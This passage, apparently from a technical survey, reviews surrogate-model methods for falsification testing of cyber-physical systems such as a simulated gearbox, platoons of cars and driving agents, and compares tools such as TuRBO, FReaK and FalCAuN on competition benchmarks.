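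Silvetti and colleagues show the difficulty with a toy system that fails only if its input stays in the lowest fifth of its range until time 0.51 and in the highest fifth from time 0.55. By their count, making the input jump in that narrow window takes nine evenly spaced control points. If each of the nine values has to land in the right fifth of its range, a random pattern succeeds about once in two million tries. But if the search also chooses when the input jumps, it needs only three numbers: the starting value, the time of the jump and the new value. A random choice of those succeeds about once in 625 tries.

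Their method therefore makes the times adjustable. It begins with constant inputs and runs a limited number of simulations to look for a failure among them. If it finds none, it gives one of the input signals a control point, which adds two dimensions (a time and a value), and searches again. This works well when simple inputs cause the failures, but otherwise the method uses some of its simulations on inputs that cannot cause a failure before it reaches those that can.

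The method also fits a separate Gaussian process to each part of a requirement and combines the probabilities. If one part holds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the estimated chance that both hold is 0.72, and the chance of a violation is 0.28. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two parts are independent, and they often aren't, since the same pedal pattern that raises the engine speed usually raises the car's speed as well.

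Silvetti and colleagues tested the method on an automatic gearbox and repeated each search 50 times. They compared it with an earlier Gaussian-process method that uses a confidence bound, and with the best of three standard methods in the S-TaLiRo package. The table gives the average number of simulations for five of their requirements.

| Requirement | Adaptive method | Confidence bound | Best standard method |
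|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 160 and engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 s, speed at most 75 for the first 10 s | 3.2 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| The same with 4,000 rpm | 8.5 | 13.6 | 43.1 |
| If speed passes 80 in the first 10 s, engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| The same with speed 90 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

The savings range from 14% to 80% compared with the best standard method. The number of simulations also varied much less from search to search, with a standard deviation of 2.9 on the third requirement, compared with 39 for the standard method. This makes it easier to decide in advance how many simulations to budget for.

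These are easy problems, though. On the first and last requirements, the best standard method was random sampling, which needed about 5 and 11 simulations. A surrogate can't save many simulations there, and good results on such requirements are weak evidence of how it would do on ones that random testing almost never breaks.

Silvetti and colleagues also experimented with requirements of the form "if this happens, that must follow". A run in which the condition never occurs passes trivially, so the tester learns little from it. They therefore first used a Gaussian process to find inputs likely to make the condition occur, and then chose the next test from among those. They tried this on a requirement that cannot fail: whenever the engine is at or below 3,000 rpm, speed is at most 100. The condition held in 87% of tests, compared with 43% for the confidence-bound method.

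### When there are many inputs

A Gaussian process needs tests close enough together to predict the score between them, and this quickly gets harder as the number of input variables grows. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, two random points are typically about 0.4 apart with one variable and about 2.6 apart with 40. With a kernel length of 0.3, the correlation between scores at points 2.6 apart is practically zero. A longer kernel length raises the correlation, but it assumes that the score changes more slowly, which may be false.

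An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty also keeps choosing tests near the limits of the input ranges, where the model is most uncertain because there are tests on only one side. This happens even in the one-dimensional example, where the search chose the endpoint with *β* = 2. With 40 inputs, about 98.5% of the space has at least one value within 5% of a limit.

Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization*, dealt with the problem by using a random linear map to reduce the number of dimensions automatically. They presented the first testing tool for cyber-physical systems that supported Bayesian optimisation, and tried it on several industrial case studies. For a system with 40 inputs, the search might choose a list **z** of five numbers, multiply it by a random matrix to get 40, and run the system on those, so that the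 Gaussian process works in only five dimensions. This can succeed if only a few combinations of the inputs have much effect on the score, since a random five-dimensional slice is then likely to contain a failure if one exists.

Ramezani and colleagues summarise the method's results as comparable to those of others such as CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples a cloud of inputs and moves it towards the lower scores without fitting a surrogate. They have two objections to the random map. First, many choices of **z** produce inputs outside the allowed range, and the method moves these to the nearest limit, so the search again tests the limits too often. Second, Deshmukh and colleagues used different maps for different examples and gave no rule for choosing one. An engineer with a new system might have to try several, and the simulations for those attempts would use up part of the same budget.

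Ramezani and colleagues instead use TuRBO, which keeps all the dimensions but models only part of the space at a time. It draws a box around the best input so far, fits a Gaussian process inside the box, and picks the next tests there. The box doubles in size after a run of successes and halves when the search gets stuck. If the box becomes too small, the method discards it and starts another.

They compared several versions of TuRBO with plain Bayesian optimisation and with three other methods:

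- πBO, which adds the tester's guess about where failures lie
- line search, which works along random lines through the input space without a surrogate
- a method that simply alternates between random inputs and corners, where every input is at one of its limits.

Each method got 20 attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. The next table averages the published success rates separately for two groups of requirements. The first group has 13 requirements that the corner-and-random method broke in every attempt. The second has 11 harder requirements, including eight that the same method never broke.

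| Method | 13 easier requirements | 11 harder requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and random inputs | 100% | 9% |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 97% | 16% |
| πBO (guess that failures lie near the limits) | 93% | about 40% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
| TuRBO, Thompson sampling | 76% | 76% |
| TuRBO, probability of improvement, *τ* = −1 | 77% | about 75% |
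| TuRBO, probability of improvement, *τ* = 0 | 72% | 70% |

Plain Bayesian optimisation looks excellent on the easier requirements, but much of its success comes from drifting towards the limits, where many of those failures lie. Testing the corners directly, without a model, did at least as well. On the harder requirements, most failures are away from the corners, so the drift is a handicap.

TuRBO has the opposite weakness. One of the easier problems has only two inputs, and its failures lie in a small region at one corner. Elsewhere, the slope of the score leads away from that region. In the version with the smallest failing region, plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded every time, after 52 simulations on average. TuRBO succeeded in 0% to 55% of attempts, depending on the acquisition function, because its box stayed around the wrong inputs.

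Ramezani and colleagues conclude that the lower confidence bound is the best acquisition function for TuRBO, but the evidence is thin because nearly all of its lead on the harder requirements comes from one of them, a property of a line of cars with 40 input numbers. The lower confidence bound succeeded there in 95% of attempts, compared with 60% and 0% for the two targets and 45% for Thompson sampling. Without that requirement, all four average success rates are between 76% and 79%. Whether the model was local or global mattered much more than which acquisition function was used.

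A good target depends on the requirement's lowest score. The lowest scores on this requirement were around −1, and the search did much better with a target of −1 than with 0. If another requirement's lowest score is −0.5, real failures would count as misses with a target of −1. The tester rarely knows the lowest score in advance, which is a good reason to prefer a rule that needs no target.

### Using a guess about where failures lie

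An engineer who suspects that full throttle is dangerous can build this into the search. πBO multiplies the acquisition function by a probability distribution π(*x*) that is larger where the engineer expects failures, and raises it to a power that shrinks over time:

*α*(*x*) · π(*x*)<sup>*β*\*/*j*</sup>,

where *j* counts the tests and *β*\* expresses the engineer's confidence. Suppose *β*\* is 10 and the guess makes the ends of a range four times as likely as the middle. At the tenth test this multiplies the acquisition value at the ends by 4 relative to the middle, but by the hundredth test only by about 1.15. A wrong guess therefore costs some simulations early on and then fades.

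Ramezani and colleagues tested πBO, which guides Bayesian optimisation with a guess about where failures lie. Their guess favoured the ends of every input's range. On one gearbox requirement with eight inputs, πBO found a failure in every attempt and averaged 55 simulations, while plain Bayesian optimisation found one in 65% of attempts and averaged 322. On three gearbox requirements with 40 inputs, where the failures were not near the limits, πBO found a failure in only one of 60 attempts.

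On a gearbox requirement with ten inputs, the failures again lay away from the limits, so the guess was wrong. πBO still succeeded in 90% of attempts, while plain Bayesian optimisation never succeeded. If the two programs had differed only in the guess, the plain one should have done better. Some other difference between them probably contributed to πBO's success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of prior knowledge.

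### Jumps, plateaus and badly chosen kernels

The squared-exponential kernel assumes a smooth score, but the score can jump when a small change in throttle moves a gear change to the other side of a deadline. In the worked example, the model predicted about a two-in-a-million chance of failure at 0.4. That figure is wrong if the score drops sharply in a narrow band around 0.4. A shorter length scale lets the model fit a jump, but it makes every test less informative, even where the score is smooth. Part-X instead fits separate models to separate regions.

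A surrogate has nothing to learn from where the score is flat. Ramezani and colleagues tested a requirement that forbids one particular sequence of gears over 15 seconds. A run either follows the sequence or doesn't, so the score takes only two values. Plain Bayesian optimisation never found a failure. The four versions of TuRBO succeeded in 25% to 45% of attempts, compared with 30% for the corner-and-random method, which does no learning.

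Even with a smooth score, the predictions depend heavily on the kernel length. The next table repeats the worked example with the same two results but different lengths.

| Kernel length | Prediction at 0.9 | Standard deviation | Chance of violation at 0.9 | Chance of violation at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 29 | 31 | 17% | near 0 |
| 1.0 | −2 | 5 | 63% | near 0 |

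With a length of 0.1, the model hardly distinguishes between the two candidates, so the search is close to random. With a length of 1.0, it predicts a violation at 0.9 from only two passing tests.

Programs usually choose the length by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigned to the observed scores. In this example, the two scores are about 35 times less likely under a length of 1.0 than under 0.3, but about equally likely under 0.1 and 0.3, so choosing between those two requires more tests.

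The form of the kernel matters too. Silvetti and colleagues got better results from a kernel derived from neural networks than from the squared-exponential kernel. The neural-network kernel allows curves that change quickly in one part of the range and level off in another, whereas the squared-exponential kernel assumes the same amount of variation everywhere.

Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, predict the score with a neural network instead of a Gaussian process, which avoids computing time that grows with the cube of the number of tests. A second network turns random noise into inputs for which the first predicts a failure. Their tool, OGAN, retrains both networks after every test. They report results on a par with those of the leading tools on the competition's benchmarks.

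The networks predict a score without an uncertainty, so OGAN explores by testing a random input with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws candidates from the second network until one has a predicted score below a threshold, which it raises with each new draw. This method is simple and fast, but it explores at random, whereas a Gaussian process can direct the search to untested regions.

### Checking the surrogate

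A tester can detect most of these problems from the test results. The basic check is to leave out each test in turn, predict its score from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual score. For a Gaussian process, a short formula gives all these held-out predictions without refitting the model each time.

Comparing the surrogate's held-out errors with those of a model that always predicts the average score shows whether it has learned anything. If the surrogate's errors are no smaller after about thirty tests, its predictions are not helping to choose inputs, and random testing would probably do as well with less computation.

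The tester can check the uncertainties by dividing each held-out error by the predicted standard deviation. Most of the results should be between −2 and 2. In the worked example, leaving out the test at 0.6 gives a prediction of 62 with a standard deviation of 36. The actual score of 30 is about 0.9 standard deviations away, well within that range. With a kernel length of 1.0, the prediction is 78 with a standard deviation of 15, and the actual score is more than three standard deviations away. One such error could be bad luck, but several would mean that the model is overconfident and that its "near 0" chances can't be trusted. A model with a length of 0.1 passes this check easily because it predicts roughly the prior mean with a wide uncertainty, so the tester needs to look at the size of the errors as well.

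A guided search chooses tests for their low predicted scores, so held-out tests from it are a biased sample of all inputs. The lowest of many predictions also tend to be too low by chance, so the actual scores will often be higher than predicted even if the model is accurate on average. Setting aside a small number of random tests gives a fairer measure of accuracy but leaves fewer runs for the search.

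Testers can check the predicted violation probabilities against the number of failures they find. If a search runs 20 tests, each with a predicted 17% chance of failing, the tester should expect three or four failures. If the predictions were correct and the outcomes independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of finding none. Such a mismatch might be caused by a poor kernel, a jump in the score or a search stuck at the limits of the input ranges. The last is the easiest to recognise, because many of the tested inputs will be at their minimum or maximum values.

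## Learning the system's behaviour and searching the learned copy

A surrogate that predicts scores learns from only one number per run. The car simulator records its signals every hundredth of a second for 33 seconds, so a single run yields about 3,300 readings each of speed, engine speed and gear. Another kind of surrogate learns from all these readings to predict how the signals change from one moment to the next. It acts as a fast copy of the system, producing a whole speed curve from a pedal pattern. The tester can apply the requirement to that curve and search the copy for failures without using any of the query budget.

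Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) argue in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that existing methods typically waste much of the information in each experiment. A learned copy also partly avoids the difficulty that score surrogates have with many input values, because it has to learn how the car responds to the pedals at its current speed and gear, which is no harder when the pedal pattern has 40 numbers instead of ten.

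### The refinement loop

The loop is much like the one for a score surrogate. The tester fits the copy to one or a few recorded runs, searches it for an input that breaks the requirement, and tries that input on the real system. If the real system still meets the requirement, the counterexample is spurious, so the tester adds the new recording to the data, refits the copy and searches again.

A toy example with a car shows what refitting can and can't do. Each second, full throttle adds 10 to the car's speed and air resistance takes away *v*²/1000, where *v* is the speed. The two balance at a speed of 100, so the car can never exceed a limit of 120. The tester doesn't know this and fits a copy in which air resistance is a fixed percentage of speed.

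1. In the first real run, the tester uses quarter throttle, which adds 2.5 per second. The car levels off at 50, so the copy's air resistance comes out as 5% of speed.
2. At full throttle the copy levels off at 10/0.05 = 200, far above the limit.
3. The tester tries full throttle on the real car, which levels off at 100. The counterexample was spurious.
4. A least-squares refit to both runs puts air resistance at 9% of speed. At full throttle the copy now levels off at 111, and the search finds no more failures in it.

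The refit made the copy more accurate near the limit but less accurate elsewhere. At quarter throttle it now levels off at about 28, while the real car reaches 50. No percentage fits both runs, so more data would not fix this. A copy with a *v*² term would have matched the car at both throttle settings after the first run alone.

Spurious counterexamples are common because the search looks for inputs on which the copy predicts failure, including those where the prediction is wrong. A search exploits a judge's mistakes in the same way, but one run of the real system exposes the copy's mistake. The opposite error is harder to notice because, when the copy wrongly predicts that a dangerous input is safe, nothing directs the search to that input. Some tools therefore run the copy's worst input on the real system even if the copy predicts that it will narrowly pass, and use the result to improve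 the copy.

### ARIsTEO: a linear copy

ARIsTEO starts from a single run of the real system. The version in the yearly competition predicts each output from its own recent values and those of the input:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>*t*−3</sub>,

where *y* is an output such as speed and *u* is an input such as throttle. With several signals, each weight becomes a matrix, so that engine speed can affect the prediction of road speed. ARIsTEO then searches the copy with the general-purpose optimiser from S-TaLiRo, using up to 1,500 runs of the copy per attempt.

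The weights are the same at every speed, so the copy can't represent a gear change. This does little harm for some requirements. In the 2025 competition, ARIsTEO broke AT53, the rule about staying in third gear, after an average of 3.9 real simulations, compared with 18.6 for random testing. It did worse on AT6b, which says that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 50 for the first eight. ARIsTEO broke that rule in only half of its attempts, while random testing broke it every time.

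The results also varied from year to year. With free choice of input shape, ARIsTEO broke the similar requirement AT6c in all ten attempts in 2025 and in none in 2026, although Khandait and colleagues describe the same settings in both years. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) mentions that the copy could also use nonlinear versions of the same equations, which engineers can generate with a standard Matlab toolbox.

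ARIsTEO's failure to break the speed limit in AT1 is surprising, since even a linear copy should be able to learn that more throttle means more speed. A likely reason is that it searches the copy with a general-purpose optimiser. The real car only just passes 120, at or very near full throttle, and the optimiser can settle on inputs that break the limit in the copy but have too little throttle to break it in the real car.

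### FReaK: a linear copy with extra variables

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (2024) introduced FReaK, which keeps the equations linear but applies them to more quantities. This method, called *Koopman linearisation*, approximates a nonlinear system by a linear one with more dimensions, as Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues explain in *Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation*.

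In the toy car, the *v*² term makes the equation for the next speed nonlinear. If the copy treats *v*² as a variable of its own, that equation becomes linear. But the copy then also has to predict the next value of *v*², which depends on *v*³ and *v*⁴. Adding those brings in higher powers still, so the list never closes. FReaK stops at 20 extra variables or fewer. They are wave-shaped functions of the state with random frequencies, and a fitting program tunes their settings. If **z** lists the original and extra variables at step *k*, the copy has the form

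**z**<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *A***z**<sub>*k*</sub> + *B***u**<sub>*k*</sub>,

where the matrices *A* and *B* come from the recorded runs. Kötz and colleagues note that for nonlinear systems in general no finite list of variables need be exact, and that such copies have trouble with systems that can settle in several different states or cycle between them.

Linear equations make the copy much easier to search. FReaK computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the copy can reach under any allowed input. It then writes the requirement as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent choices, such as when the car breaks the limit. A solver finds the run with the lowest robustness in the reachable set, and FReaK tests that run's input on the real system.

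For a simple speed limit, the solver only has to find the worst moment. Nested requirements are much harder. Under CC4, one of the requirements for the line of five cars, every moment in the first 65 seconds must be followed within 30 seconds by the start of a five-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 apart. A run breaks CC4 if there is a starting moment after which every five-second stretch that begins within 30 seconds contains a gap below 8. If the solver checks the gap every 5 seconds, there are 14 starting moments, each followed by seven stretches with two checks in each, which makes 14 × 2<sup>7</sup> = 1,792 combinations. With checks every 2.5 seconds, there are 27 × 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 43 million. A good solver rules out most of them without trying each one, but *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues,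 2025) identifies this step as the method's bottleneck. FReaK limits the number of combinations by using coarse time steps.

FReaK's developers tested it on the 19 benchmarks of the 2022 competition. On 16 of them, it needed fewer simulations on average than any entrant. It also reliably broke three requirements that no entrant had broken consistently.

### FalCAuN: a learned automaton

FalCAuN replaces the continuous signals with a small alphabet. For the car, it allows three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100) and two brake pressures (0 and 325). It can change them every two seconds. At each step it records only which side of the requirement's thresholds each output is on, such as whether speed is above 120.

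It learns a *Mealy machine* from these sequences, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the output and next state for each state and input. A model checker then examines every path through the machine. The six pedal settings allow 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, different patterns over 20 seconds, but many lead to the same states, so the checker does not have to check each one separately.

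*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) presents FalCAuN, which searches a learned machine for a path that breaks the requirement. If FalCAuN finds one, it tries that path on the real system, and if the system doesn't fail, it uses the result to improve the machine. If it finds none, the machine may be wrong, so FalCAuN looks for an input on which the machine and the real system differ. Earlier methods often did this with random inputs. FalCAuN uses robustness to guide the search, because if the real system can fail and the machine can't, they must differ on the failing input. If it finds no difference, it concludes that the system meets the requirement, though Waga notes that this conclusion is not always correct.

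The learned machine describes the system rather than a particular requirement, so a tester can reuse it to check other requirements. In Waga's experiments, FalCAuN scaled much better with the number of requirements than Breach, which starts each search from scratch.

Learning the machine takes many simulations. FalCAuN falsified AT1 in every attempt in 2025, but needed 448 simulations. The small alphabet probably helped, since it contains the failing pattern of full throttle and no brake. But it can't express a throttle position of 35% at the control points, which another failure might need.

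### FlexiFal: decision trees and neural networks

One of FlexiFal's two methods trains a neural network to predict the system's outputs from its inputs. The method then searches the network with adversarial attacks, which are algorithms designed to find small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. If a counterexample is spurious, meaning the real system doesn't fail on it, the method adds a constraint to the requirement to exclude that result and searches again. This prevents the same false alarm but doesn't correct the network's predictions for similar inputs.

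The other method, which FlexiFal uses in the competition, fits a decision tree to the robustness scores, so the tree is a score surrogate, although the method uses the same loop. The tree splits the inputs by conditions such as "throttle in the second segment above 70", and each branch ends in a leaf with a predicted score. FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one nearest zero if there is none. The conditions along that branch define a box of inputs, which FlexiFal searches for a failure. If it finds none, it runs more simulations and grows a new tree.

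An engineer can read the branch as an explanation of the failure, which is harder to get from a Gaussian process. The method first needs enough simulations to grow a tree, so it is slow on easy requirements. One such requirement, CC1, limits the gap between the last two cars to 40. In the part of the 2025 competition with fixed input shapes, the method needed 192 simulations on average for CC1, and random testing needed 16. On AT6b, where failures are rarer, the method needed 265 and random testing 472. But these averages leave out the simulations its developers used to choose the size of the first data set by trial and error for each requirement.

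### The 2025 competition

The next table shows results from the part of the 2025 competition in which teams chose their own input shapes, with the usual limits of ten attempts and 1,500 simulations per attempt. Each figure is the average number of simulations, followed in brackets by the number of successful attempts if fewer than ten succeeded. ConBO-LS and Part-X both use Gaussian processes to predict the score. AT2 limits engine speed, and CC5 is another nested requirement on the gaps between cars.

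| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | FalCAuN | FReaK | ConBO-LS | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | never | never | 448 | 4.8 | never | 34.9 |
| AT2 | 7.6 | 29.0 | 128 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| AT6a | 74.4 | 24.4 (5) | 501 | 7.4 | 187.4 | 134.3 |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 397.0 (5) | never | 6.2 | 544.6 (9) | 212.2 |
| AT6c | 185.2 | 276.5 | 449 | 5.9 | 249.0 | 200.5 |
| CC1 | 10.4 | 27.9 | 198 | 3.6 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
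| CC4 | never | never | 666.2 (5) | 176.7 | never | never |
| CC5 | 28.5 | 31.4 | no result | 48.2 | 42.3 | 45.8 |

The averages leave out unsuccessful attempts, so they make a tool that often finds no failure look more efficient than it is. On AT6a, ARIsTEO averaged 24.4 simulations and random testing averaged 74.4, but if ARIsTEO's five unsuccessful attempts each used all 1,500 simulations, it used about 1,500 for every failure it found. The organisers also could not confirm FalCAuN's results on CC4.

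FReaK did best on every requirement in the table except CC5, where random testing was faster. It was also the only tool to break a requirement for a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, succeeding in all ten attempts after an average of 45 simulations.

Part of FReaK's lead could come from its choice of input shapes. In the other part of the competition, Khandait and colleagues fixed the shapes for all tools. FReaK needed 24.6 simulations for AT6a, compared with 156.6 for random testing and 304.5 for ConBO-LS. The ranking was the same, but FReaK's lead over random testing shrank from a factor of ten to a factor of six. FReaK needed more simulations than random testing on AT54, the rule about fourth gear (103 against 48), and its average for CC4 rose to 1,350.

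These are counts of simulations, and the competition does not report how long each tool took. On a simulator as fast as the car's, fitting the copy and solving the integer programs could easily use up the time FReaK saves.

### Was the comparison with Bayesian optimisation fair?

FReaK, which copies the system, used 7.4 simulations on AT6a, and ConBO-LS, which predicts the score, used 187.4, but the two figures are not directly comparable. ConBO-LS shared one budget among all ten of the car's requirements and searched for inputs that would break any requirement not yet broken, so many of its simulations were not aimed at AT6a in particular.

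ConBO-LS also began with 100 samples chosen without a surrogate. Its median on AT6a was 82 simulations, so at least half of its ten successes came before the surrogate had chosen any tests. The same is true of nine of the 16 requirements it broke in this part of the competition, so those results mostly measure how common the failures are.

Part-X represents score surrogates more fairly. It searched for each requirement separately and began with only 20 unguided samples, although it also uses simulations to map the failing region. It falsified AT1, which random testing never did. On AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, it was roughly level with random testing overall, while FReaK needed six or seven simulations for each. FReaK's advantage over score surrogates on these requirements therefore also holds against Part-X.

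The scale problem probably explains much of this. AT6a combines engine speed with road speed, so the engine margin can mask the road speed in the scores that a score surrogate learns from. FReaK's copy learns from both recorded signals in every run, even when the score is useless.

### Optimal control over learned dynamics

Kötz and colleagues wanted a copy that could be nonlinear and still be easy to search. Their method, FalConN, builds it in two stages. It first trains a small neural network to predict how fast each part of the system's state is changing, so that

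d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*),

where *x* is the state, *u* is the input and *f* is the network. This is a *neural ODE*, short for neural ordinary differential equation. Engineers who know some of the physics can write that part of the equation themselves and leave the network to learn the rest.

FalConN then uses *symbolic regression* to look for a short formula that behaves like the network. A program combines arithmetic with exponentials, sines and cosines, and keeps the formulas that fit best. FalConN chooses among these by how well they reproduce whole runs, because small errors in the rate of change can add up. In one example, a formula with a complexity of 23 reproduced the runs better than one with a complexity of 30 that fitted the rates of change more closely.

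With a formula, the search becomes a problem in *optimal control*: choose the input at each time step so that the copy's run has the lowest possible robustness. A solver can compute exactly how a small change in each input value would change the run. Robustness itself is awkward here because it takes minimums and maximums, which have corners. FalConN replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation,

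min(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*m*</sub>) ≈ −(1/*k*) log(e<sup>−*ka*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>−*ka*<sub>*m*</sub></sup>).

The smooth approximation is always below the true minimum. Kötz and colleagues use *k* = 2, so a run with a margin of 1 at each of 100 moments has a true minimum of 1 but an approximate minimum of 1 − (log 100)/2 ≈ −1.3, which looks like a violation. They list this as one of three sources of spurious counterexamples, along with a badly learned copy and time steps that are too coarse. They also kept the length of the time steps fixed, because a solver that could change it might produce a "failure" by taking steps too long for the equations to stay accurate.

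One test of FalConN used a magnet that a neural-network controller holds above a coil. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target position, it must return to the target within two seconds and stay there for one second. FalConN was limited to ten runs per attempt instead of 1,500. It broke this requirement in all ten attempts, after an average of three real runs, and broke a version with a looser tolerance after an average of 2.4. It broke a third requirement in six of ten attempts.

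On the looser version, FReaK needed 31 simulations with free input shapes and 534 with fixed ones. But FalConN had more freedom than either part of the competition allows. The rules let the target jump at most once every three seconds in one part, and fix it at three constant values in the other. FalConN's solver could choose the target freely at every step, and it found failures by moving the target too rapidly for the magnet to settle. These failures show a real weakness if the target can move this way in use, but FalConN's extra freedom makes the comparison with the other tools unfair.

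### Copies with several modes

A single smooth equation poorly describes a system that switches between kinds of behaviour. In the line of five cars, for example, each following car chases, keeps its distance or brakes, depending on the gap ahead. *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, 2026) extends the method to such *hybrid* systems.

The method cuts each recorded run into pieces wherever the behaviour seems to switch. One network sorts the pieces into modes, and a separate neural ODE learns the motion in each mode. To learn when switches happen, the method fits a flat boundary through the states where they occurred, using a curved one only if the flat one fits badly. The tester has to guess the number of modes. The experiment allowed three, one more than the cars could reach, and training left the extra one unused.

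The search then follows the slope of the smoothed robustness. The slope is reliable only while small changes in the input don't change the order of the modes, so the starting point matters. The method draws many random inputs, runs them on the copy, and starts from one with a low score, adjusted for its distance from earlier tests.

### The 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues published the 2026 results in July. FReaK did not take part, and the figures for ConBO-LS and Part-X were carried over from 2025. One of the two new entrants, GLLMPro, has a language model propose the inputs, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do. It broke AT1 on the first simulation in all ten attempts.

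The other was CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning. A network chooses the next pedal positions from the car's current outputs, and a monitor rewards it at each step according to how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per attempt. With fixed input shapes, it needed an average of 30.7 simulations to violate AT1 and 34 to 53 to violate AT6a, AT6b and AT6c. FReaK's 2025 figures are still lower, at 4.5 for AT1 and 15 to 25 for the other three.

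On the line of cars, the ranking of the methods depends on the requirement. The next table again gives the average number of simulations with fixed input shapes. The neural hybrid copy was tried five times on each requirement, with at most 20 simulations per attempt.

| Requirement | Random | FReaK (2025) | CRLFal (2026) | Neural hybrid copy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 16.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
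| CC2 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| CC3 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| CC4 | never | 1,349.9 | 43.6 (8 of 10) | never |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| CCx | 396.7 (6 of 10) | 1,723.6 (7 of 10) | 39.8 | 19.0 (1 of 5) |

FReaK's average for CCx is above the competition's limit of 1,500, so at least one attempt must have exceeded it. The neural hybrid copy beat FReaK on CC5 but was slower on the first three requirements, and its small budget makes its results on CC4 and CCx hard to judge. CRLFal did far better than either on the two hardest requirements.

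Results from these cars may also generalise poorly to other systems. Kötz and Åkesson found that the competition's model differs in some details from the published design it is based on. When they corrected the model, searches found violations of all six requirements almost immediately.

### What the gain depended on

The efficiency of a search depended more on which surrogate a tool used than on whether it used one. On AT6b in 2025, with free input shapes, random testing needed 251 simulations to find a failure. The tools with surrogates that found one needed between 6 (FReaK) and 545 (ConBO-LS), and FalCAuN never found one.

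FReaK had an advantage because the same physical laws apply at every moment of a run, and a few numbers, such as speed and gear, capture all the information about the past that affects what happens next. Every moment of a recording is therefore an example of the same rule, so a copy of the system can learn the rule from a handful of runs and apply it to pedal patterns very different from those in its data. CRLFal doesn't learn a copy, but it also works through the run step by step and gets feedback along the way.

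ARIsTEO has a model of behaviour over time but often did worse than random testing, so such a model is not enough. The form of the equations also has to suit the system, and the search has to make good use of the copy. The competition results don't separate the effects of the equations from those of the search. That would require running FReaK's solver on ARIsTEO's copy, or ARIsTEO's optimiser on FReaK's copy.

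A single prompt gives a tester much less data, usually one reply and one grade, with no short list of numbers comparable to speed and gear. A chatbot produces its reply one word at a time, but each word can depend on all the text before it, so a copy that predicted the reply step by step would itself have to be a language model. Training it would take a lot of compute and far more than a few dozen replies. For prompts, it is usually more practical to use a surrogate that predicts the score, which is the kind that had trouble on AT6a.

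## Testing driving software, trained agents and perception systems

Unlike the simulated gearbox, a language model gets its behaviour from training and takes text as input. Cars and robots controlled by neural networks also have trained behaviour, but the tester still describes each test with numbers that specify, for example, the bends in a road or a starting position. These systems therefore show how surrogates work on learned behaviour without the added difficulties of text.

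Some of these networks take camera images as input, but the tester doesn't have to search over pixels. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tests a driving agent that receives images of 160 by 120 pixels, or 57,600 colour values. It varies only the 24 numbers that define the road's shape, from which the simulator renders the images. *Bayesian Safety Validation* similarly tests a runway detector by varying the aircraft's position on its approach.

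### Surrogates inside a genetic search

Testers of these systems often pair the surrogate with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of tests, combines and mutates the best ones, and discards the rest. An ordinary genetic algorithm runs every candidate in the simulator. With a surrogate, the algorithm uses predicted results to choose which candidates to combine and mutate, and runs only the most promising in the simulator. The surrogate may be a classifier that predicts pass or fail, or a regressor that predicts a score. Many tools then refit the surrogate, as in the basic search loop.

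SAMOTA (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) applies this design to driving software with several safety requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians. It treats each requirement as a separate objective, which avoids the scale problem. Its surrogates are Gaussian processes, polynomials and radial basis functions, the last of which build a prediction from bumps centred on chosen points. Haq and colleagues tested Pylot, a driving system made of several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. SAMOTA found violations more efficiently than random testing and similar searches without a surrogate.

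A tester still has to decide when a prediction is good enough to replace a run. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, fit several types of surrogate at once and use whichever is currently most accurate. They skip the simulator only if the surrogate's error could not change the predicted verdict. If the error is about 10, a predicted score of 30 counts as a pass, but a predicted score of 5 requires a real run. This produced sets of labelled tests that were at least 33% larger and at least 28% more accurate than those from any one of seven surrogate types used alone.

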